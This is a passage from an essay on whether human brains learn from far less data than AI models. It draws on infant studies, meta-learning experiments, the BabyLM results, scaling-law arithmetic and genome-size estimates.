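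Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The screen either stopped when it reached the box or kept going as if the box weren't there. The babies looked longer when it kept going, which suggests they expected the hidden box to stop the screen. Critics replied that babies might simply prefer to watch a screen that moves further.

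Even if the babies did expect the screen to stop, they had already been watching solid objects for five months and could have learned to expect it. Evidence from newborns is harder to explain by learning, but it concerns simpler abilities. In 1991 Mark Johnson and colleagues reported that babies less than an hour old turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face-like pattern than one with the same features scrambled. Preferring a rough arrangement of shapes is much simpler than recognising a person, but it could still have a large effect on learning, because a baby who keeps looking at faces collects a lot of data about them.

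Slightly older children have biases that help them learn words, such as assuming that a new word refers to a whole object, using other people's gaze as a clue, and extending a name to things of the same shape (Qiu and Leong, 2026, *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*). A child can learn a word from hearing it once and remember it a week later. Adults still rely on earlier assumptions about objects, for example when they play an unfamiliar video game.

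### Fast and slow memory

The brain also has more than one kind of memory. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records particular events, while the neocortex slowly learns what many events have in common.

A single learning system would struggle both to remember specific events and to learn what is typical. Suppose you record how far from the office door you park each day. A learner could keep one estimate and move it some fraction of the way towards each new distance. If the fraction is 1, the estimate always matches today's distance but keeps no information about earlier days. If the fraction is 0.01, the estimate settles near the average distance, but it won't help you find your car tonight. A learner with two memories can do both jobs if one is updated by a large fraction and the other by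 a small one.

Slow learning also protects what a network has already learned. McClelland and colleagues suggested that the hippocampus replays recent events to the neocortex little by little, mixed with older ones, which would prevent the kind of forgetting that transformers showed in the picture task. Researchers have since recorded this kind of replay in sleeping rats. Damage to the hippocampus also has roughly the effects the theory predicts. Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides to surgery in 1953, could no longer remember new events but kept much of his older knowledge. The neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned, so the division isn't absolute.

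A language model also has a slow memory, its parameters, and a fast one, the text of the conversation, but most deployed models have nothing like the brain's replay to connect the two.

### Teaching a network to prefer simple languages

A network's bias can come from its starting weights as well as its structure. McCoy and Griffiths set an LSTM's starting weights by training it on artificial languages. One such language consists of the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A computer program generated the languages by combining a few building blocks, such as "repeat this" or "choose one of these", and it produced simple languages more often than complicated ones.

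The method is a kind of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In each round, the researchers made a copy of the network, trained it on strings from one language and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds, the starting weights made this family of languages easy to learn.

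McCoy and Griffiths tested the LSTM that had trained on practice languages on 56 artificial languages. They compared it with an identical LSTM that started from random weights and a program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi that searches explicitly for the simplest rule that fits. The ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the program to do equally well, whereas the LSTM that had practised needed about as many as the program. When McCoy and Griffiths left the "repeat" block out of the practice languages, the network became worse at languages with repetition, which suggests that the network had learned the bias they intended.

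The benefit for English was smaller. On all 8.6 million words, practice improved perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.66. It helped more when data were scarce. In a preprint of the same paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported that practice improved the perplexity of a small network trained on about 270,000 words from 57.4 to 51.2. Networks that had practised were also generally better at following long nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used the same approach to help networks learn new concepts from a few examples.

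*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that these results show less than they seem to, because practice gave the network a good starting point but no lasting preference for simple rules. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on each new language only briefly. When Well and colleagues continued the training, the network increasingly memorised its examples and became worse at predicting new strings.

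Another test used a language in which a number of A's is followed by the same number of B's. A network trained on 1,000 strings with at most 16 A's correctly predicted where strings should end for up to 38 A's, but was wrong for every longer string. Training on 100,000 examples raised that limit only to 45. The rule-finding program learned the actual rule, which works for any length. People would also lose count in a long string, but they could state the rule.

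This is a serious objection to the claim that the network acquired the same bias as the rule-finding program, but a weaker one to the claim that practice can give a network a bias at all. Starting weights that make some solutions more likely are an inductive bias in the ordinary sense, even if enough further training removes it. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that people acquired their biases in this way.

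### Children and networks learn what a modi is

If practice can change a network's biases, a comparison between children and networks depends on what each has already learned. In February 2026, Qiu and Leong compared 24 children aged five to seven with a convolutional network. Over video calls, the children learned six invented categories with names such as "modi" and "zorg". A modi might be defined by its size, shape or surface pattern.

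For each category, a child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. The researcher named the objects in one, three or all six of the pairs, for example by saying that both were modis. For any other pairs, the researcher said, "Look at these!" The child then had to pick out the modis from 12 new objects. Half of the categories used well-matched pairs, in which the important feature was easy to isolate. In the rest, other features made it harder to isolate.

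The network saw the same kinds of pairs, and the researchers repeated its training from 20 random starts. These were the average scores with well-matched pairs:

| What defined the category | Children, one named pair | Networks, one named pair | Children, six named pairs | Networks, six named pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |

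Children learned shape from a single named pair, while the networks did barely better than guessing. The reverse was true for size, and the difference was even larger with poorly matched pairs. The networks scored 100 per cent on size however many pairs had names, while the children scored between 48 and 62 per cent. Overall, naming more pairs helped the networks but made no reliable difference to the children.

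Each kind of learner had a bias that suited some categories and not others, so neither was better on all of them. An average over all the categories would have hidden this. The children's preference for shape is useful outside the experiment, because a large cup and a small cup are both cups.

The comparison was not quite even. For the pairs without names, the researchers told the network, but not the children, whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The scoring also differed slightly, since the children's score was how many of the six category members they identified, while the networks' score covered every picture, including those of objects outside the category. The children had also already spent years learning the names of things. Qiu and Leong suggest testing pretrained networks next, which would make the comparison fairer in that respect.

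### Whether a bias can be learned

A learner needs some bias before it can learn anything, because without one it can only choose at random among the rules that fit its data. But this first bias can be very general, and the learner can acquire more specific ones from experience. Griffiths and colleagues explain that a network trained on many small sorting tasks in which the right answer always depended on shape could learn a bias towards shape and apply it to the next task. If colour determined the answers instead, the network would learn a bias towards colour. They argue that pretraining can have a similar effect, so a pretrained network may have quite different biases from an untrained one with the same architecture.

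Children may learn their preference for shape in much the same way. In a small experiment published by Linda Smith and colleagues in 2002, 17-month-olds spent several weeks learning invented names for objects grouped by shape. They began to extend other new names by shape too, and outside the laboratory they learned names for objects faster than children who hadn't had the lessons. Qiu and Leong cite similar work by Reuben Feinman and Brenden Lake, in which simple networks acquired a shape bias from only three or four examples and then learned more efficiently.

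Having helpful biases at age five therefore doesn't show that evolution built them in, so we can't count all of them as part of the brain's original design in the fourth premise. Learning a bias also takes data. McCoy and Griffiths's network had 25,000 rounds of practice before its first test language. A child must have gotten the corresponding experience earlier in childhood or from evolution, which could pass on only as much as a genome can specify.

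Architecture still matters when a system learns a bias. McCoy and Griffiths found that their method worked less well on transformers than on LSTMs, probably because LSTMs are better at some of the operations the practice languages require. If children learn useful biases from a few weeks of lessons, something about their brains must make that possible.

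## Whether people learn from less data, and why

Children bring biases to most of what they learn, but acquiring some of those biases also took data. The third premise of the case for thinking more highly of the brain is that it needs far less data than a machine. That premise is about the total amount of data, which includes the data children used to acquire those biases.

Patel's figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood comes from a simple count in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026. A person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. If we assume 16 waking hours a day until the age of 18, that makes:

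2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

If a leading model trains on 10 trillion or 100 trillion tokens, the ratios are:

10 trillion / 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion / 200 million = 500,000

Patel's upper figure, close to a million, would require training a model on about 200 trillion tokens. The leading American companies rarely publish how many tokens they train on, but some developers of open models do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion, which gives ratios of 75,000 and 180,000.

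These ratios don't measure sample efficiency exactly, because people and models end up with different skills. The model has learned dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that anyone could come close to a language model on questions across so many subjects. A model that only had to talk like an ordinary adult would presumably need less text, though nobody knows how much less.

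### Driving and robot arms

Patel also compares how much data people and AI need to learn physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the 16 years of life before that, Patel writes, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

We can check this with figures from Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), which argues against such comparisons. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software in control. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the teenager's waking life. Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles, or only about 70 times the teenager's waking life at the same speed. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, so Patel's range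 is about right for Waymo only if simulated driving counts. Companies also may not train on every mile their cars drive.

Patel's other example is that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas AI systems trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with one. But the person already knows how to do tasks like folding a shirt and only has to learn how the controls move the arm, while the AI system has to learn both.

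Knoche thinks most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons like this. People start with a lot of knowledge and take in sensory data that word counts leave out. They can also practise in their imagination, and they have very large brains.

### What players know before the game starts

In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge helps people learn a simple video game. The game had ladders to climb, spikes and monsters to avoid, and a key that opened a door. Most people finished it in under two minutes, although nobody had told them the rules.

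The researchers then disguised the game in several ways. They replaced the objects with plain blocks, added blocks that did nothing, hid which surfaces a player could stand on and made objects with the same function look different. They also turned one version on its side, so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way. Each disguise slowed people down, and when the researchers masked the main visual cues together, people took more than 20 minutes. Many of them moved almost at random and relied on memorising what had worked.

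In a smaller game of the same kind, the researchers tested these disguises on a program that learned by seeking out novelty. Most of them hardly affected it, because it had started without any information about what ladders were for. It did get slower when objects with the same function looked different.

Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster at this game. The true figure may be higher, because even in the hardest version players knew that objects continue to exist and that pressing a key moves a character.

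Pedro Tsividis and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2021 by giving a machine some of what people know. They built in the assumption that a game contains objects, physical interactions and characters with goals. The program inferred each new game's rules from what it observed and planned its moves by simulating what might happen next. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as quickly as people, within minutes of play.

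The program isn't a neural network, and its designers wrote the assumptions by hand, so it doesn't show that a network could learn as fast. But together the two studies suggest that people learn games quickly mainly because of what they already know, not because they learn better from each new example.

They don't show where that knowledge comes from. People learn about ladders during their lifetimes, and that takes data. The expectation that objects persist may be partly inherited. If so, it counts as part of the brain's solution architecture, and evolution provided some of what a model gets from pretraining.

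A network can get some useful starting knowledge without any real data. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of shifting, wordless patterns, generated by applying simple rules to a grid. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. Training first on the patterns even worked better than training first on ten times as much web text. This improvement takes little computation, but it is very small compared with a ratio of 50,000.

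### Practising in imagination

People can also think through an action before they take it. EfficientZero V2, a program that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does something similar. As it plays, it learns a model that predicts what each action will lead to. Before it moves, it simulates a few possible actions, spending most of its simulations on the ones that look best. It also revisits old experience with its latest model, so it can learn from the same event more than once.

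Researchers tested it on 26 Atari games with 100,000 decisions per game, about two hours of play. They scored it like this:

score = (program's points − points from random play) / (human points − points from random play)

A score of 1 matches the human standard. The program's median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, so it exceeded that standard on both measures after only two hours. The mean is misleading because a few huge wins pull it up. In *Asterix* the program scored 62,000 points and people scored 8,500, but in *Private Eye* it scored about 100 and people scored roughly 70,000. It beat the human standard in 15 of the 26 games. It mostly lost in games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time. In those games it also helps to know things such as what a key is for.

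Steve Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count toward the amount of data a learner uses. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, in one case 40 million times. If a later version played only 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learned. A person replaying a chess game in their head isn't paying much attention to anything else, so imagined practice takes up some of a human lifetime.

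This is partly a disagreement about what to measure. EfficientZero V2 needs little data from the world, which is what sample efficiency usually means, but it needs a lot of practice in total. For a robot whose mistakes break things, the amount of real data matters more. If we want to know whether the brain has a better way of learning, the total amount of practice matters too.

Byrnes believes the brain uses a more data-efficient learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He expects that once somebody does, a single consumer gaming chip could train a human-level AI from scratch. He bases that guess mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and only partly on the brain's sample efficiency.

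Byrnes also proposes a fairer version of the driving comparison, in which any existing general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. If this produced a good driver, he argues, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do.

Knoche agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing but thinks the size of the car's computer is also a serious limit. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at low precision. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than that. Knoche thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with a few additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is much less than 16 years of life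 but still hundreds of times more driving than a teenager needs. Nobody has run either experiment.

### Sight, hearing and touch

Two estimates suggest that children learn from more data than language models, if visual input is counted in bytes. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 57 times as many bytes as a large language model's training text contained. Knoche revised the estimate using a lower data rate for each nerve fibre, measured in guinea pigs, and a larger collection of text. He calculated that by the age of 12 a child has received roughly 4 to 15 times as much visual data as a leading open model gets from text.

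However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since a baby who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives an enormous number of them. Gwern points out that most sensory input is repetitive and predictable, and that estimates usually put the information in a picture at no more than a few hundred or thousand tokens. Patel estimates that a person senses tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. By that estimate, models would have 100 to 10,000 times as much data as people, instead of 50,000 to 500,000 times. A complete comparison would also count the pictures that many models now train on.

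Blind people provide a better test of whether the extra data matter. Byrnes estimates that more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind are not far less capable than sighted people, which suggests that the volume of data does not explain human intelligence. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that blind children learn to talk much as sighted children do. One blind girl even used "look" to mean exploring something with her hands.

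Deafblind people are a more extreme example. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch and graduated from college. Her case isn't clear-cut, because she had already seen and heard for more than a year and later had an exceptional teacher, but it does show that a person can learn this much without a petabyte of video.

Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent. The word count is doubtful, because a deaf child in a family that signs gets plenty of language. Deaf children who get no usable language early in life often have lasting trouble with grammar. So people need language, even though they can do without most of their sensory data.

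The evidence rules out the idea that children learn so well simply because their eyes supply so much data, but sensory experience may still be important. A blind child can learn what a cup is by drinking from one, and may learn as much from a little experience of that kind as from a great deal of text.

### How much a bigger network would help

A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data, lets us estimate how much of the brain's efficiency could come from its size. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

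*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that even the best possible model would make, because text is not perfectly predictable. The next term is the error from having too few parameters, and the last is the error from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28.

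The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. Suppose a developer has divided a fixed budget between the two in the best possible way. Raising *N* by 1 per cent and lowering *D* by 1 per cent should then make no difference to the loss. The change in *N* cuts the size term by about *a* per cent, and the change in *D* raises the data term by about *b* per cent. These effects cancel when:

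*a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ

The size term is therefore *b*/*a*, or about 0.82, times the data term. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The size term disappears, so the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, *D*′. This is the amount at which the data term alone is as large as the two terms were together:

*B*/*D*′ᵇ = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ

(*D*/*D*′)ᵇ = 1 + 0.28/0.34 ≈ 1.82

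*D*/*D*′ ≈ 1.82 to the power of 1/0.28 ≈ 8.5

Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the original data. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the original estimates, and their corrected exponents raise that share to about a seventh. Patel concludes that making current models bigger can't close a gap of thousands of times or more, and that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether".

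The factor of 8.5 applies only to a model with the best split between size and data. Developers often train small models on far more text than that split calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula implies that an infinitely large model could match its loss with about 270 billion tokens, a 55th as many. That is still more than 1,000 times what Patel thinks a person takes in, so Patel is right that enlarging current models would not close the gap with people.

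Extending this to the brain is much less certain, because the formula compares learners that reach the same loss in predicting the next token. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict text better than people do. If people never reach a large model's loss, we can't use the formula to calculate how much data they saved. People also have other abilities that the loss doesn't measure.

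Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the formula to transformers with at most about 16 billion parameters. If we treat each synapse as a parameter, which may be wrong, the brain is nearly 10,000 times larger than the largest of these. The models all started from random parameters and learned by gradient descent, mostly from text they saw only once. A learner with a different starting point or learning rule could have different exponents. So the brain may well follow a different curve, but we can't tell from the formula whether the cause is a better algorithm, a better starting point or a different response to size.

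Gwern suggests that size helps only with the right kind of training. On this view, ordinary training lets a network settle on solutions that rely heavily on memorising. Training a far larger network on a small, varied set of examples, and changing its weights in unusually large steps, might push it out of those solutions until it found more general ones. Something similar happens in small networks that first memorise a set of sums and then, after much more training, learn the rule. The theory would also explain why people remember so little of what they read but generalise well from it. Gwern calls the proposal speculative, and testing it properly would take a model with trillions of parameters.

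### A child's share of words

Gwern also thinks human learning looks fairly ordinary in like-for-like comparisons. In one example, Justin Wood's laboratory raised newborn chicks in boxes where the only object they ever saw was on a screen, and the chicks learned to recognise it from new angles. In 2023 Wood and colleagues trained vision transformers on simulated views from inside such a box, and the transformers learned to do the same.

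For language, the nearest equivalent is the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by 12 or 13. Another category allows 10 million. Most entries are tested on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

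*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from the first three rounds and related studies. The best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score just under 90 per cent, and their combined answers score 96 per cent.

That is close to an individual adult's score. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models in the third round did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which had trained on trillions of tokens, at least 10,000 times as many as they had. A large model must therefore be learning something other than basic grammar from nearly all of its training text.

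Models learn about the world from some of their training data. The small models did little better than guessing on a test of everyday knowledge, and they scored lower than both Llama and people on a broader set of language tasks. They also couldn't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanism for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times as many words as Patel's person takes in by adulthood. Children can follow a new instruction long before adulthood.

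The models are also weaker at rare grammatical constructions. Bazin and colleagues describe a test of the constructions that linguists cite as evidence for innate grammatical knowledge. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent, where guessing would score 50. It did barely better than chance at forming questions, and more training text didn't help. Children have roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

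Even these comparisons favour the models in one respect, because most are trained on the same text several times. The third round allowed up to ten passes, or a billion words in all. The organisers argue that people can also relearn from their memories. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified this assumption for grammar. The hippocampus replays recent experience, but not a whole childhood word for word.

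### Why curricula have helped so little

Curricula, which start models on simpler text much as children first hear simpler language, have been among the most popular methods in the competition but have rarely won. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first round, mentions one curriculum that produced significant improvements. Bazin and colleagues conclude from later rounds that ordering text by hand, for example by sentence length or variety of vocabulary, gives no consistent benefit.

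Adjusting the training to the model's own progress seems to work better. One winner of the third round trained by filling in hidden words, and its training procedure more often hid words that the model predicted poorly. This resembles choosing examples by their current loss. Overall, though, Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the architecture or the training objective worked best.

These results are compatible with the experiment in which people and networks learned to sort bugs better when the exceptions came late. In that experiment, the researchers knew which oversimplified rule learners were likely to start with, and they designed the order to correct it. Nobody knows what the equivalent order would be for English, and a long sentence isn't necessarily an exception to a rule.

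*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries that used the most computing power tended to do best. The organisers then limited how many times a model could go through its training text, and in the third round the relationship mostly disappeared. Some of the early progress therefore came from repeated training on the same text.

Models trained on speech to and by children scored about the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently, since a good model of a child should benefit from a child's surroundings. That inference is weaker if children don't need much speech addressed to them, as the recordings from the Mayan village suggest.

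### Video from a child's head

Text leaves out the things that words refer to, so some researchers train networks on recordings from cameras that young children wear. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), the network learned which words went with which objects and could apply the words to examples it hadn't seen. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to three children, with about seven times as much data.

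A larger test had much worse results. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two types of network on 863 hours of video from young children, then tested them on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction. Both scored near chance. When trained instead on a similar number of captioned photographs, the same types of network did almost as well as a model trained on pictures from across the web.

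The researchers trace the difference to how rarely people describe what a child is looking at. A parent may be talking about lunch while the child looks at the carpet. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how much better the words matched the accompanying picture than a random one. The captioned photographs scored 0.92 and the children's recordings 0.01.

This is some of the best evidence for the third premise, because the data came from children and the networks could learn very little from them. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a recording doesn't include what the child touches or exactly where the child is looking. The child can also point at something and wait for an adult to name it.

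Networks do far better when they only have to learn to see. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on pairs of video frames less than half a second apart. It received all of the first frame but only a tenth of the second, and had to fill in the rest. This required using the first frame to determine what things looked like and the few visible patches of the second to determine how they had moved.

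The researchers could then test the network by changing its input. If they shifted a small patch of a cup, for example, the network predicted that the rest of the cup would move too but the table would not. These predictions showed which parts of the picture it treated as one object, although nobody had trained it to separate objects.

After training on 868 hours of video from children, the network was right more than 90 per cent of the time about which of two points was further away. It was nearly perfect at most of the simple physical predictions, such as what happens to an object when a hand removes its support. It also rivalled several systems that learned from human labels. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. That is about two weeks of a toddler's waking life, though the recordings were spread over nearly two years and so were more varied than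 two ordinary weeks.

For this kind of vision, children no longer have an obvious advantage in data, though the tests left out some of what infants know, such as that a hidden object still exists. Another leading video model learned much less about physical events from the same recordings, so a good training objective can evidently make up for a lot of missing data.

### The cost of each new skill

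Prior knowledge doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. If it did, a model that had already read trillions of words should learn a new skill very quickly, but developers hire hundreds of experts to teach it a single office skill. Patel adds that the model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

However, models can learn quickly within a prompt. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini translated it about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Ou found that the newest models also improve at a board game with practice, almost as much as people do.

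A model usually doesn't retain what it learns from a prompt once the prompt is gone. It can save notes and reread them, but that is more like keeping a manual on the desk than learning the job. Developers hire so many experts partly because they want the skill to last. They also want it to work reliably for millions of users with different requests, which is more than we expect of a student who has just finished a course. Patel's comparison therefore overstates how slowly models pick things up, but it describes well how inefficiently they learn things permanently.

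### What remains of the gap

In a fair comparison, the difference between how much data people and AI models need depends on the task. To see depth and tell objects apart, models may no longer need more data than people. To learn basic grammar, a model needs about as many words as a child hears, but it goes through them several times. In about half of the Atari games tested, a program needed no more real experience than a person, although it practised far more in simulation.

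The gap is much larger for using language as an adult does. Dividing Patel's ratios by 8.5 to allow for size lowers them to about 6,000 and 60,000. They would fall further if the model only had to learn what one person knows, but nobody has measured by how much. At the low end, today's transformers need at least 12 times as many words as a person before they can learn reliably from examples in a prompt. The remaining gap is therefore between about ten-fold and tens of thousands-fold, and most of that uncertainty is about how to count what a large model knows.

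The third premise is still true of language, but not of everything the brain does. Years of accumulated knowledge can explain why an adult learns a new game so quickly, but not a five-year-old's grammar, since the child has heard only about 50 million words and may not be able to read. Blind children also learn to talk, so what children see is unlikely to be the main reason either. The remaining explanations are the way the brain learns, what it starts with, and what children get from touching things and dealing with other people.

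## Whether evolution finely tuned the brain

Children may need so little data partly because of what their brains start with, and evolution supplied most of that. The fourth premise of the case for thinking more highly of the brain is that this starting design is unusually well set. Some people go further and call it finely tuned, meaning that most small changes would make it clearly worse. Evolution can only have set what parents pass on, mainly through the genome, so the answer depends on how much information a genome can hold.

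### The size of the genome

The human genome contains about 3.1 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so two bits are enough to record each one:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

*Lost in translation* compares the amount of information in the genome to an old compact disc. Patel's often-quoted figure of 3 gigabytes allows eight bits for each letter, as text files do, but a DNA letter needs only two.

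Now suppose the brain has 100 trillion synapses and each needs only one bit:

100 trillion × 1 bit = 12.5 terabytes ≈ 16,000 × 775 megabytes

Describing the wiring takes even more information, because one bit can record whether a synapse is strong or weak but not which neurons it joins. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that picking out one neuron from 100 billion takes about 37 bits. At 37 bits per synapse, the total is about 460 terabytes, or roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain, since yeast needs many of the same genes to stay alive.

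A small animal's genome can be large enough to specify all the connections between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which ones connect needs 302², or about 91,000, bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits. The wiring is also largely the same from one worm to the next.

Evolution therefore can't have set most of the human brain's connections one by one, but it could have set the rules by which they form. The size of the genome limits how detailed those rules can be, but not how good they are. For example, twenty bits are enough to pick the best of a million designs.

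### Wiring a network from a short rule

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck". The genome can still hold wiring rules, because they take up little space. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" will wire a grid of any size. In real brains, growing axons find their partners using chemical tags on the surfaces of neurons. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that axons also follow gradients of gene activity, which form because cells with a recent common ancestor have similar gene activity.

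In Zador's view, most animal behaviour comes from wiring of this kind rather than clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Different species of deer mice dig different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, but Zador thinks we too learn quickly because we have built-in circuits to learn with. Rats, for instance, have an innate tendency to map space. The hippocampus starts doing this the first time a pup explores outside the nest, though the pup has to learn each particular map.

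Zador suspects that the bottleneck may even help by forcing evolution to find general rules instead of memorising solutions. He cites the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, as evidence that evolution could have made our genome larger. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences, so a genome can grow a lot without holding much more useful information.

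Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how far a rule can compress a working network. They gave every unit in an ordinary network a label of ones and zeros to stand in for a neuron's chemical tags. A much smaller network took the labels of two units and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair could produce all the wiring. In one case, a network with 1,973 parameters generated one with 636,010.

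The researchers trained the large network a little, adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections, used the small one to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle. These were the scores of the generated networks before any further training, on tasks where guessing would score 10 per cent:

| Task | Compression | Generated network, untrained | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
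| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

On the video game *BeamRider*, the generated network played almost as well as a trained one even at about 3,500-fold compression. That is well short of 16,000-fold, let alone 600,000-fold. But the smallest possible rule grows very slowly with the size of the network, because doubling the number of units adds only one digit to each label. Nobody has tested whether a rule that short could produce a useful network the size of a brain.

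The networks still relied on data to get these scores. For the digits, the researchers ran 500 cycles of 10,000 images each, so they showed the large network five million images, many of them repeats, before testing its "innate" ability. As with evolution, most of the learning took place in earlier generations. But the comparison is loose, because each generation passed on what it had learned, which animals can't do through their genes, and the researchers used gradient descent, while evolution has only selection.

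A good start also didn't make the networks better at learning. The network for photographs began at a higher level and then improved at the same pace as a network that had reached that level from random weights. The experiment shows how evolution could give a brain a lot of ability at birth, but it doesn't explain why people learn new things from so few examples. The method adjusted only the wiring, and Shuvaev and colleagues suggest adjusting the learning rule as well.

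Some evidence suggested that compression favours general solutions. With ordinary training, a simulated cheetah often learned to move forward by tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. Cheetahs controlled by networks generated from a compressed rule always ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger. But a rule made for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) similarly distinguishes between solutions that suit only past challenges and ones that also work when conditions change, and natural selection can produce either. A brain suited only to past challenges might be very precisely adjusted and still be bad at mathematics, which our ancestors never needed.

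### Setting the rewards

Marblestone suspects that evolution put its detail into many specific loss functions, which would fit through the bottleneck easily. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he adopts Steve Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and hippocampus, starts out with very little knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed from birth and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem.

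According to Marblestone, squirrels and people have similar learning subsystems but different steering subsystems. Young squirrels learn to bury nuts because they pay attention to acorns, and human babies learn to talk because they pay attention to faces and voices. Rewards for surviving or having children would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution made things like food, warmth and play rewarding, and these lead to useful skills.

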